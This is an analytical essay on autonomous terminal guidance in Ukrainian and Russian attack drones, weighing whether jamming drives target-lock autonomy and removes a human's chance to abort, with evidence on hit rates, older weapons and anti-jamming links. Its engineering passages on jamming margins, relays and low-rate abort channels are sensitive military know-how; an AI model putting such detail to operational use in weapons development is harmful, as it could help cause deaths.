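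This is area search over a very small area. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But people chose the gas station, and most of what was wrong with the attack follows from that choice. The missing antenna matters more than the classifier for whether the strike could be called off. If the investigators are right that the drone could not receive an operator's commands, its no-abort interval lasted from launch to impact.

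Ukraine has tested such weapons as well. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces are trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) gives more detail on the test that Kokhanovskyy described. The drones lost contact after entering a set area near Bakhmut, searched it and attacked. The developers say that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards, which would show that the drones hit something but not how they chose it.

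### Limited autonomy or a step toward autonomous weapons

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for discussing particular systems instead of "AI" in general. They call "last mile" autonomy the most constrained form of AI-enabled autonomous weapon and include in it software that takes over when jamming cuts the link. They argue that many such weapons are not properly autonomous in use, because a human normally controls them and the software is a backup for when that control fails. They expect mostly problems with reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes.

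This is a fair description of TFL-1, but Wood and colleagues' "limited" category covers more than weapons locked on a target that a person has selected, such as one marked truck. It also includes weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people, such as an anti-ship missile that picks one vessel out of a group. Wood and colleagues also call the takeover after link loss a "fail-safe", meaning that the mission can still succeed. Engineers usually use the word for a device that becomes harmless when something breaks, which here would be a drone that ends its attack.

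People who see last-mile guidance as a step toward autonomous weapons can cite The Fourth Law's plans. The company told CSIS that such guidance is the first of five steps to full autonomy, and that automatic targeting is the third. But Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without making a product that people could be sure of. Companies with different long-term plans can therefore build the same tracking module.

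The most common definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and object that it is broad enough to include landmines. They propose a basic definition to which people add whatever details their purpose requires. For the question of calling off an attack, the detail to add is whether an order can still reach the weapon, which the usual labels leave out.

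### When the lock jumps to another vehicle

Suppose a pilot marks a military truck in a column and the drone locks on. Jamming then cuts both links. The truck passes behind trees for three seconds, and when the view clears, the software locks onto a similar vehicle, which the drone hits instead. It is unclear whether the pilot or the software selected that target.

The software can easily pick the wrong truck after its target passes behind trees. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 50 metres in three seconds. Since the driver may have braked while out of sight, the software has to search that whole stretch, and with 25 metres between vehicles it will find two or three candidates. A simple tracker might choose whichever patch of the image looks most like its last view of the target. A classifier that can only distinguish trucks from other objects might rate all the candidates equally.

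Something similar has happened. According to the Institute for the Study of War, combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris rather than a second vehicle. The footage shows that a lock can move off its original target, but it doesn't establish whether the Lancet still had its link.

Wood and colleagues would count a jump as a targeting mistake by a weapon with limited autonomy. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion by reading the Pentagon's definition to mean that a weapon is fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select targets without a human. The drone was able to pick a new truck, but nobody had authorised it to do so, so it would not count as fully autonomous on this reading.

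That describes the weapon reasonably well but the attack poorly. A human selected one truck, but the software then compared several vehicles and picked a different one, which the drone hit. The same thing happens in free selection. Reacquisition always carries this risk when more than one object fits, so it differs less from the higher grades than the table suggests.

An article in Just Security describes a related problem, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance has found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it may attack tanks that never belonged to the formation, and the article argues that this would break the chain of human judgment. The commander could at least have foreseen the search and forbidden it, whereas the pilot who marked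 the truck had no reason to think he was ordering a search.

A pilot with both links working could see the marker slide onto the wrong truck and turn the drone away. Without the links, the drone breaks off the attack only if its software is programmed to do so when a match is doubtful.

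## Does jamming push militaries toward terminal autonomy?

The argument that jamming takes away the chance to call off a strike has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Near a defended target, jamming cuts the control link at the end of the flight.
2. Weapons that need the link then miss too often.
3. Armed forces respond by moving terminal guidance onto the weapon.
4. Nobody can stop a weapon that has no link.
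5. So jamming removes the chance to abort.

Corbett, a US Army officer who writes for the Modern War Institute, argues the first three. He calls the link's vulnerability a fundamental problem and wants drones that fall back on preset tasks when jamming cuts them off. Valle (2026), a Norwegian trade-press article, is headlined *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (roughly, "Jamming is forcing AI drones forward in Ukraine"). Valle adds that pilots still fly the drones by hand and that neural networks steer only the last part of the flight.

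The CSIS study comes closest to connecting jamming, terminal autonomy and the loss of the chance to abort. It describes a drone that locks on from outside the jammer's range and continues with no human in the loop, and counts this as a benefit. It also says that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but they can't do so once the link is gone.

Corbett's own example departs from the argument at premise 3. His hypothetical drones lose their link, search preset areas for enemy equipment, and fly back toward their operators until the link returns and they can report their findings. People then decide whether to strike. An army can therefore respond to jamming with autonomy and still leave the decision to attack to people, at least when the drone is a scout. However, an FPV drone on a one-way flight has little battery to spare for flying back to regain contact.

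### Where the link fails

Premise 1 holds for many targets in Ukraine. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters report published by the Christian Science Monitor, describes how jammers that once protected only the most valuable equipment became common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Jamming threatens the control link most when the jammer is on the target itself.

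But jamming coverage has gaps, and the heaviest jamming is not always at the end of the flight. According to CSIS, Russian jammers form a strip about 60 kilometres wide along the border. A Ukrainian drone bound for a refinery crosses this strip long before the terminal phase.

Flying low among trees and buildings can also break the link near the target, so losing it there doesn't prove jamming. The War Zone considers automatic terminal guidance just as useful against link loss from low flight as against jamming.

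### How much onboard guidance improves the hit rate

Most of the evidence for premise 2 comes from two sets of figures. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate in most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. The official said jamming was the main problem and expected AI-operated drones to achieve hit rates of around 80 percent.

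CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation, in which it includes guidance over the last stretch, makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. The success rate rises from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, and CSIS says several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but it gives no count of flights.

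| Source | Ordinary drones | With onboard guidance | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | A statement for ordinary drones, a prediction for AI |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and makers |
| Jajcay, 2024–2025 | 43% | None given | One team's count of its own sorties |

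The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot's previous hit rate. An increase from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is a gain of about three and a half to four times. Starting from 10 percent, the same end point would be a gain of seven or eight times. For a highly skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50 percent of the time, it would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

Skill seems to matter a lot, judging by the official's own numbers. Most units hit three to five times as often as new pilots at their worst, although both fly on the same front against the same army. Experienced pilots may also be better at avoiding jammers, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is as large as the whole improvement CSIS credits to the software.

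Jajcay's count gives a rough ceiling on how much removing jamming alone could raise the hit rate. Of every 100 drones his team flew, enemy jamming brought down 31, and 43 hit their targets. If the jammed drones had otherwise hit as often as the rest, the team's hit rate without enemy jamming would have been about 62 percent, a relative increase of less than half. A target lock would have produced a smaller gain, since some of the drones presumably met jamming before the pilot had found anything to lock on to.

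So either the crews behind the CSIS figures lost a much larger share of their drones to jamming than Jajcay's team did, or much of the gain comes from the software doing things unrelated to jamming better than a tired or inexperienced pilot. CSIS attributes the low success rate to pilot skill, jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets, but doesn't say how many misses each one causes.

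### Why the figures are hard to trust

The people who supplied the numbers were mostly buying, selling or promoting the technology. The official's 80 percent was a forecast made in 2024, and eight months later the CSIS study reported a nearly identical figure as a finding. Crews may have confirmed the forecast by then, or the people CSIS interviewed may have been repeating a number they had heard.

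It is also unclear what counts as a success. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a drone with this guidance to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. That is probably close enough to hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily where the hit would do the most damage. A pilot steering by hand toward the thin armour at the back of a tank is attempting a harder shot. The comparison means little if one count includes any hit and the other includes only destroyed targets.

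The choice of which flights to count can make the gain from the lock look much larger. In an invented example, crews launch 100 ordinary drones and 100 with the lock, and 60 of each get close enough to see the target. Of those, 20 ordinary drones and 45 with the lock hit it. Dividing the ordinary hits by all 100 launches, but the lock's hits by the 60 flights in which a pilot used it, gives rates of 20 and 75 percent, nearly a fourfold gain. Counting both the same way gives a gain of a little over twofold.

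Jamming also makes it harder to confirm whether strikes succeeded. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, the maker of Underdog, told Reuters that crews could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. By then his company had delivered more than 10,000 guidance modules. He said they had definitely destroyed three tanks, along with many logistics targets. Many of the modules were probably still unused, but the gap between modules delivered and strikes confirmed shows how little anyone could verify.

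The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* describes a 2026 government trial in which seven companies tried to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Brave1 is the state's defence-technology cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and finish the attack while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three tries.

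This is better evidence than a sales brochure because every company faced the same task and one failed, but it is consistent with a wide range of hit rates. If every company's drone hit half the time, six or more would pass in only about one in 16 such trials, so the real rate was probably higher. At 60 percent, six or more would pass in almost one in four. The trial can't distinguish a hit rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent, and the ministry doesn't give the number of hits.

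More importantly for premise 2, the published scenario includes no jamming and no manually piloted flights for comparison. A useful test would have the same crews fly both kinds of drone under jamming, with the kind chosen at random for each target. It would count every launch and record which vehicle each drone hit. The ministry's trial and the CSIS interviews both fall well short of this.

The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. Crews could have achieved this by flying ten times as many of these drones, with no improvement in the hit rate.

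### A small gain is enough

Premise 3 can hold with less than a threefold improvement in the hit rate. CSIS reports that The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $50 to $100, while Jajcay put the materiel for one sortie at about $500. The average cost of a hit is the cost of a sortie divided by the hit rate, or about $1,160 for Jajcay's team. Adding the module would lower that cost if the hit rate rose above 47 percent at the module's lower price or 52 percent at its higher one. His team would have reached either threshold by turning fewer than a third of its jammed flights into hits.

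For a new pilot who hits 10 percent of the time, the module pays for itself if it raises that rate to 11 or 12 percent. An army that distrusts every published success rate would still have good reason to buy it, whether its drones miss because of jamming or for some other reason.

Reuters reported in 2024 that automated drones were in high demand among soldiers looking for ways to beat electronic warfare. Vovchuk said his company's software made it worthwhile to attack jammer-protected targets that had previously used up too many drones.

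Armies also counter jamming in other ways, such as controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. UNN reports that in a 2026 trial, FPV drones from eight Ukrainian makers hit targets up to 25 kilometres away under several kinds of electronic warfare. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, did not say whether the drones relied on better links or onboard guidance. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that makers at another Brave1 event showed FPV drones that can change frequencies, alongside guidance modules.

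Better receivers can sometimes restore accuracy under jamming. Russia's guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), and researchers credit modernised satellite equipment. The bombs have no pilot link that could fail, so this navigation example proves nothing about control links.

Premise 3 is therefore right that jamming gives armies an incentive to adopt terminal guidance, but jamming also pushes them toward several other remedies. Terminal guidance is attractive because it is cheap, fits on existing drones and still works when the other remedies fail.

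### How common target lock is in late 2026

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The state's purchase was not the whole market, since NORDA alone had sold more than 15,000 modules to drone manufacturers by November. Kateryna Chernohorenko, then deputy defence minister, told Reuters that the military used such systems in a targeted way in special operations.

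The technology has since spread. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units now fly The Fourth Law's drone, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that soldiers can choose from 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace. Ukraine reportedly used 10,000 Hornets in three months, as many AI drones as it bought in all of 2024.

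None of this evidence shows what share of Ukrainian attack drones have a target lock. Azhnyuk, the company's founder, says that Ukraine will make more than seven million FPV drones this year (Kakissis 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). One percent of that would be 70,000 drones, enough to supply dozens of units, so the reports of wide use are compatible with either a very small share or a fairly large one. The defence ministry still says that the technology needs scaling up, and Valle wrote in June that pilots flew the drones by hand until they were near the target. Most Ukrainian attack drones probably still lack a target lock, though it may be routine in some units.

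Russian numbers are even less certain. Russia is expected to make more than seven million drones this year, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). The Lancet, the V2U and some Molniyas carry software that can track or search for targets, but there is no public count of these drones. Ukrainian military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko told UNN that Russia may be one or two steps behind in certain areas.

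### Other reasons to automate the last stretch

Ukraine is short of soldiers. NPR reports that in many places it has fewer than ten per mile of front, and that they mostly hide underground and tell drone crews where the Russians are. The drone crews do much of the killing, so more of them would help, but pilots take time to train. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to fly by hand used to take many hours of practice. CSIS also describes taking soldiers out of direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central goal, and an army outnumbered by Russia's would want that even without jamming.

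A related hope is that one person could handle many drones. Target lock does little to help, because a pilot who hands over 500 metres from the target saves only about 25 seconds at 45 miles an hour. To free the pilot for other work, the drone also has to find its own way and search for its own target. A shortage of pilots therefore pushes militaries beyond drones that track a marked truck, toward drones that search an area. The Fourth Law wants a pilot to do no more than launch the drone and mark a point on a map. According to CSIS, Ukrainian swarms were still small experiments in 2025.

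Target speed is another reason to automate the final approach. CSIS puts the delay between a drone and its pilot at two to three seconds. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place it has already left. Drones that intercept other drones face the same problem at higher speeds. RBC-Ukraine says that interceptors increasingly rely on automatic guidance, which helps them cope with bad weather and human error as well as jamming. Fiducial Defense, a Dutch company that tested such guidance in Ukraine, told UNITED24 Media that its purpose is to help operators and make interception more stable.

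Terrain would break the link even without enemy action, and distance adds to the problem. A relay drone overhead can carry the signal around a hill, but CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable.

Some drones may operate without a radio link to avoid detection. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, told UNN that AI can make Russian strike drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to detect. A drone that sends no video gives its enemy no signal to find. Avoiding detection is a response to electronic warfare, which includes listening for signals, but not to jamming. It could lead an army to remove a link that still works.

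How much of the present technology would exist without jamming is a matter of judgement. These are the most plausible answers:

| Development | Would it have come without jamming? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target lock for the last few hundred metres | Yes, but probably later and on fewer drones | Terrain, moving targets and unskilled pilots |
| Cruise control through a jammed stretch | Hardly | A pilot with a good link can fly that stretch |
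| Camera navigation in place of satellites | Mostly not | Satellite navigation is easier when it works |
| Automatic guidance for interceptors | Yes | Fast targets and delayed video |
| Area search by drones that transmit nothing | In part | Fewer pilots, long distances and a lower risk of detection |

### Weapons from before the drone war

Several older weapons gained terminal autonomy for reasons that had little to do with jamming. The Javelin missile guides itself, so its gunner can take cover after firing. The Switchblade had an autopilot for its final run before Ukrainian FPV drones did. According to The War Zone, the autopilot helps the weapon hit moving targets and reach places where the operator may have no line of sight.

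The American LRASM, an anti-ship missile made by Lockheed Martin, fits the jamming argument much better. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme with the US Navy in 2009. They wanted a missile that could find a particular enemy ship with less help from data links, satellite navigation and reconnaissance aircraft, because a capable enemy would try to deny all of these. LRASM still has a data link for updates in flight.

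Even for LRASM, jamming is only part of the reason for terminal autonomy. A missile flying at around 900 kilometres an hour takes about 25 minutes to cover 370 kilometres, and a warship at 30 knots can move about 23 kilometres in that time. Unless someone keeps sending the missile the ship's new position, it has to search for the ship. For that reason, the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile that entered service in the 1970s, switched on its radar near the end of its flight. The threat of jamming made the search more demanding, since LRASM has to tell its target from other ships with less outside help.

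Israel Aerospace Industries built the Harpy to destroy air-defence radars. It circles over an area, waits for a radar to switch on and dives at the source of the signal, without an operator choosing that radar. A simple receiver can find a radar by its transmissions, so nobody needs to watch a picture. Jamming does not explain this design. A radar crew can counter the Harpy by switching the radar off.

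The company's later Harop added a camera and a two-way link to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack if civilians come into view. The camera also lets the Harop hit a radar that has stopped transmitting. So the company put a person back into the attack partly because a person made the weapon more useful. But the operator can abort only while the link works, and an enemy with good jammers would create the same pressure toward terminal autonomy as with FPV drones.

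Rules of engagement can discourage the use of autonomy, as they did with Britain's Brimstone missile. The Royal Air Force brought it into service in 2005 to destroy columns of armoured vehicles. Its radar can search an area that the aircrew has set in advance and pick out vehicles there. In Afghanistan, the rules required a person to identify the target, which made the autonomous mode largely unusable. The manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser seeker, so from 2008 a person could mark the exact target with a laser spot.

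The change returned the choice of target to a person. Whether the crew can also abort a strike depends on how long the missile needs the laser spot, so Brimstone is better evidence about who chooses the target than about whether the crew can abort. Radio jamming doesn't affect a laser, but smoke and cloud can.

Brimstone is weaker evidence against the jamming argument than it looks, because the Taliban were not jamming British weapons. The Royal Air Force could therefore tighten human control and lose few hits. Jamming makes that control harder to keep, as the American drone maker Skydio later found. CSIS reports that Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where electronic warfare was minimal or absent. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the X2's communications and damaged the company's reputation.

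These weapons show that commanders' rules and a better camera can restore the operator's role. But none of these examples involves an army that restored that role under heavy jamming and accepted the extra misses.

### Cause, contributing cause or justification

Jamming helped spread target lock in Ukraine and is probably the main reason it spread so quickly. Soldiers asked for a way around jamming, officials named it as their main problem, and the modules are clearly useful against a target carrying a small jammer. This supports UNN's description of electronic warfare as "one of the main drivers" of autonomous systems, but the evidence that it is the only one is poor. Terrain, moving targets and novice pilots would have created demand for the same module even without jamming, and in Jajcay's count enemy jamming caused only 31 of 57 misses.

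Jamming is one of several causes of terminal autonomy across all weapons. Javelin, Harpy and Harpoon had it for other reasons decades ago. American plans for a new military command emphasise scale and cost. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on defence than the US spends on attack. The mission statement doesn't mention jamming. It covers all unmanned systems, so it is weak evidence about terminal guidance in particular, but cheap mass production would appeal to the Pentagon even if radio links were perfect.

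People can use jamming to justify more autonomy than it requires. If a pilot marks a truck from 500 metres, outside the range of a portable jammer, the software has to follow the truck but doesn't have to choose it. The drone has to select its own target only if the link fails before anyone can see and mark one. This happens with wide-area jamming, on very long flights, and when the software can lock onto a moving vehicle only at 150 metres. The military need is real in those cases, but anyone who cites it has to show that one of them applies.

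Companies have little reason to make that distinction. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, told LB.ua in October 2026 that the development could no longer be stopped. His company sells tracking today and is working on automatic targeting. It also plans drones that fly whole missions in radio silence, which would save pilots as well as defeat jammers.

The reason for automating the dive also affects whether the pilot can abort. When an army does it because pilots are inexperienced or the video arrives late, the control link can stay up, and the pilot can still turn the drone away, as the test pilot did with Underdog. When an army does it because jamming or hills block the signal, the link is already gone by the time the software is most useful. So even if jamming explains only part of the move toward terminal autonomy, it may account for most of the attacks that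 nobody can stop.

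## Can a more resilient link keep human abort possible?

Jamming can damage a link without destroying it, so premise 4, that nobody can stop a weapon that has no link, does not cover every jammed drone. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) lists lost data, delays and an unstable control link among the effects of jamming. A link too slow or patchy for steering may still carry a short message. Other links, such as optical fibre, use no radio signal to jam. If an order to abort can still reach a drone that is steering itself, jamming may push armies toward terminal autonomy without taking away the chance to call off a strike.

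### Changing frequency, spreading the signal and aiming the antenna

In frequency hopping, the operator's transmitter and the drone's receiver switch channels together in an order that both have stored. A jammer whose crew does not know the order has to cover every channel, so only a small part of its power falls on the one in use. With 50 channels, the gain is about 17 dB. In the earlier 10-kilometre example, a drone whose control link fails at 0 dB would lose the link about 1.2 kilometres from the jammer with hopping, compared with 5 kilometres without it.

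An enemy who can follow the hops removes much of this gain. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, describe how armies record a radio's hopping pattern to predict which frequencies it will use. A group of linked radios can also track the changes as they happen and keep a jammer on the right frequency. Hopping also needs precise timing, and jamming satellite navigation can disrupt the clocks that keep the two ends synchronized. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs* (2025) adds that drones using these methods struggle to pick good frequencies when the interference is complex.

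A transmitter can also spread each bit over a much wider band than it needs, following a code that the receiver knows. The receiver uses the code to gather the signal back together, while the jamming, which doesn't follow the code, stays spread out. According to *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025), this can put a signal below the background noise, where the enemy may not notice it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming-Resistant UAV Communications*, object that hopping and spreading support only low data rates. This is a serious drawback for live video, but it hardly affects an order to abort, which contains very little data.

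Directional antennas instead rely on where the operator and jammer are relative to the drone. Near the target, the operator is behind the drone and the jammer is in front of it or below, so an antenna that receives mainly from behind would favour the operator's signal just when the jamming is strongest.

Wang and colleagues get a similar effect with two ordinary antennas and software. The operator's transmitter regularly sends a short sequence that the drone already knows. The software combines the two antennas' signals in the way that best reproduces this sequence, which cancels the jamming. In a laboratory test, the receiver decoded the operator's signal when the jamming was 40 dB stronger. In the 10-kilometre example, this would keep the control link working until the drone was about 100 metres from the jammer.

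The bench test was fairly easy, though, because it used a single jammer sending a single tone and involved no flight. The method also needs more antennas than there are jammers, so a two-antenna receiver can handle only one jammer. In simulations, a four-antenna version made fewer errors than older methods against three jammers, but a small attack drone has little room for four antennas.

### Relays and satellites

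None of these methods gets a signal through a hill. A relay drone high above the target area can pass the signal around the hill, and it is also closer to the attack drone than the operator is. If the attack drone is 100 metres from the jammer, a relay 1 kilometre from the attack drone, transmitting at the same power as the operator, cuts J/S from 40 dB to 20 dB.

But the relay's receiver can be jammed too. If the relay hovers 1 kilometre from the jammer and 9 kilometres from the operator, the jamming it receives is about 19 dB stronger than the operator's signal. The relay helps only if it can resist jamming better than the attack drone can, perhaps because it is large enough to carry a good directional antenna or a satellite terminal. Watling (2025) notes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that reconnaissance drones can act as relays, but that armies have to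 expect the enemy to keep shooting some of them down.

In a mesh network, each drone passes messages on to others, so an order can take another route when one fails. The last drone still needs a neighbour close enough to reach it, and every extra transmitter gives the enemy something to detect. Some researchers propose relays that reflect the signal off electronically controlled surfaces rather than retransmitting it. Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications*, describe the versions that would use a whole swarm as conceptual and far from working. They also cite a US military standard that specifies delays below a tenth of a second. Steering a diving drone by hand requires that speed, but an abort order could arrive a second late and still be useful, which makes it easier to route through several relays.

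A satellite terminal's antenna points at the sky, away from a jammer on the ground, and hills rarely block its view. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber* reports that Ukraine has recently expanded its use of Starlink on attack drones. The Kyiv Independent had considered Starlink not worth mounting on cheap one-way drones, but a terminal now costs only about $300, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. The link is still vulnerable to steep dives and to limits imposed on the network, as Hornet crews and Starshield users found.

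### Optical fibre

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread, thinner than fishing line, that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* traces their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia deployed them against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region. Jammers and hills do not block the signal. As long as the thread holds, the pilot has a clear picture and can turn the drone away until just before impact.

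This matters for premise 3 as well, because pilots with a good video feed may not want the software. One experienced drone commander told Watling that "my pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". He said the lock made attacks much less effective except against certain kinds of target. Watling lists air-defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. CSIS reported a three- to fourfold gain from the lock, but it was comparing the lock with ordinary drones that often lost their link, whereas the commander was describing pilots who still had theirs. If he is right, an army with better links would automate fewer attacks.

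Fibre-optic drones are common but still a minority. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (January 2026) quotes a Ukrainian analyst, Serhii Melnyk, who put them at no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the Ukrainian state supplied its forces with 352,000 of them. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimated that fibre-optic models made up 15 to 20 percent of Russia's FPV drones in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives higher shares, 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. Those figures put Ukraine ahead, which is hard to reconcile with its commander-in-chief's statement in January that the country was still catching up.

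Soldiers have trouble counting these drones because they emit no control signal. An officer in Ukraine's Azov brigade told the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal in May 2026 that his side mostly identifies them after destroying them, or from the cable they leave behind. He thought Russia still used radio-controlled drones more often.

Figures for Russia's supply of fibre-optic cable differ too widely to show how many drones it could equip. According to 404 Media, exports of the cable to Russia peaked at 717,500 kilometres in November 2025, enough for about 36,000 drones carrying 20 kilometres each. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* puts Russian consumption in 2025 at nearly 60 million kilometres, enough for about 250,000 such drones a month. Perhaps one source counts cables and the other counts the fibres inside them.

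#### Range, weight and price

Most Ukrainian units fly fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres. Some crews fly them much further, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) quotes an expert who puts the longest recorded cables at 50 kilometres. But the spool can weigh more than a kilogram, and the FPV drones that Jajcay flew carried at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive. A longer cable therefore means a smaller warhead, as UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped* explains. Bloomberg, cited by 24 Kanal, reports that the warhead loses much of its effect beyond 15 kilometres.

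The fibre has also become more expensive because data centres compete with armies for it. UA.News reports that the price rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000, about twice what Jajcay's team spent on a whole sortie. 404 Media reports a much smaller rise, from $2.33 in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, so the price probably depends a lot on the month and the grade of fibre. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Militarnyi that 35 kilometres of fibre cost $700 before labour, while a Starlink terminal cost 18,000 hryvnias, or about $420 at his exchange rate. He thought it simpler to fit the terminal.

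The cost comparison depends on distance. Even at $30 a kilometre, a 10-kilometre spool costs about as much as the lower estimate for a terminal. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, another account of the Financial Times report, warns that Kyiv may no longer be able to afford fibre-optic drones. This seems more likely for long-range models than for short-range ones.

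#### When the thread breaks

Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that the fibre still does not always unwind properly in flight. A manufacturer said a kink, uneven winding or too much tension is enough to ruin a spool. One crew commander described three or four supply runs under fire with drones that turned out to be defective. The Azov officer said that various outside factors can snap the cable in the air, and that soldiers on the ground can damage it deliberately. He added that fibre-optic drones fly lower and more slowly than radio-controlled ones, so mobile teams shoot many of them down before they reach the target.

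None of these accounts gives a breakage rate, so it is hard to know how often a break takes away the pilot's chance to abort. A break cuts commands and video together, as losing a satellite does. But a jammer cannot cause a break, and there is no obvious reason for breaks to cluster in the last few seconds, the way radio failures do near a jammer.

### An order of a few dozen bits

Steering by hand takes a steady stream of commands, while an abort takes one short message. An abort could therefore have a separate channel that is far too slow for steering but much harder to jam.

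A receiver works out each bit by adding up the signal energy that arrives while the bit lasts. If the transmitter keeps the same power but makes each bit last a thousand times as long, the receiver collects a thousand times as much energy per bit. Jamming that resembles random noise partly cancels itself out over that time, whereas the signal keeps adding up. So if the operator cuts the data rate from 50,000 bits a second to 50, at the same power and over the same bandwidth, the channel gains:

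10 × log₁₀(50,000 / 50) = 30 dB

In the 10-kilometre layout with equal power, the ordinary control link fails at a J/S of 0 dB, 5 kilometres from the jammer. The abort channel works up to 30 dB. It reaches that limit about 310 metres from the jammer, where the operator is about 31.6 times as far from the drone as the jammer is. For a drone flying at 30 metres a second, this shortens the no-abort interval from 167 seconds to about 10.

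These figures are illustrative and do not describe a weapon in service. They assume free space, a straight flight, noise-like jamming and a receiver that gets the full benefit of the slower rate. A fifty-bit abort order also takes one second to send at this rate, and the drone then has to turn away.

The enemy can respond by raising the jammer's power. The table shows where both channels fail as that power rises and the operator's stays the same.

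| Jammer power relative to the operator's | Ordinary control link fails at | Abort channel fails at | Time to impact when the abort channel fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5 km | 310 m | 10 seconds |
| 10 times | 7.6 km | 910 m | 30 seconds |
| 100 times | 9.1 km | 2.4 km | 80 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 9.7 km | 5 km | 167 seconds |
| 5,000 times | 9.9 km | 6.9 km | 230 seconds |

The last row is plausible. *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication* (2025) simulates a one-kilowatt airborne jammer against a user with at most 200 milliwatts, a power ratio of 5,000. Even at that ratio, the abort channel would cover almost the first third of the flight, while the ordinary link would fail about 140 metres after launch.

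However, soldiers in a trench can't easily produce a kilowatt. Watling and Sylvia point out that troops on foot need batteries or a generator for their jammers, and that anyone who transmits becomes a target. Strong jamming also disrupts the jammer's own side. In Ukraine, both armies often reduce their jamming temporarily so their commanders can see video from their own drones.

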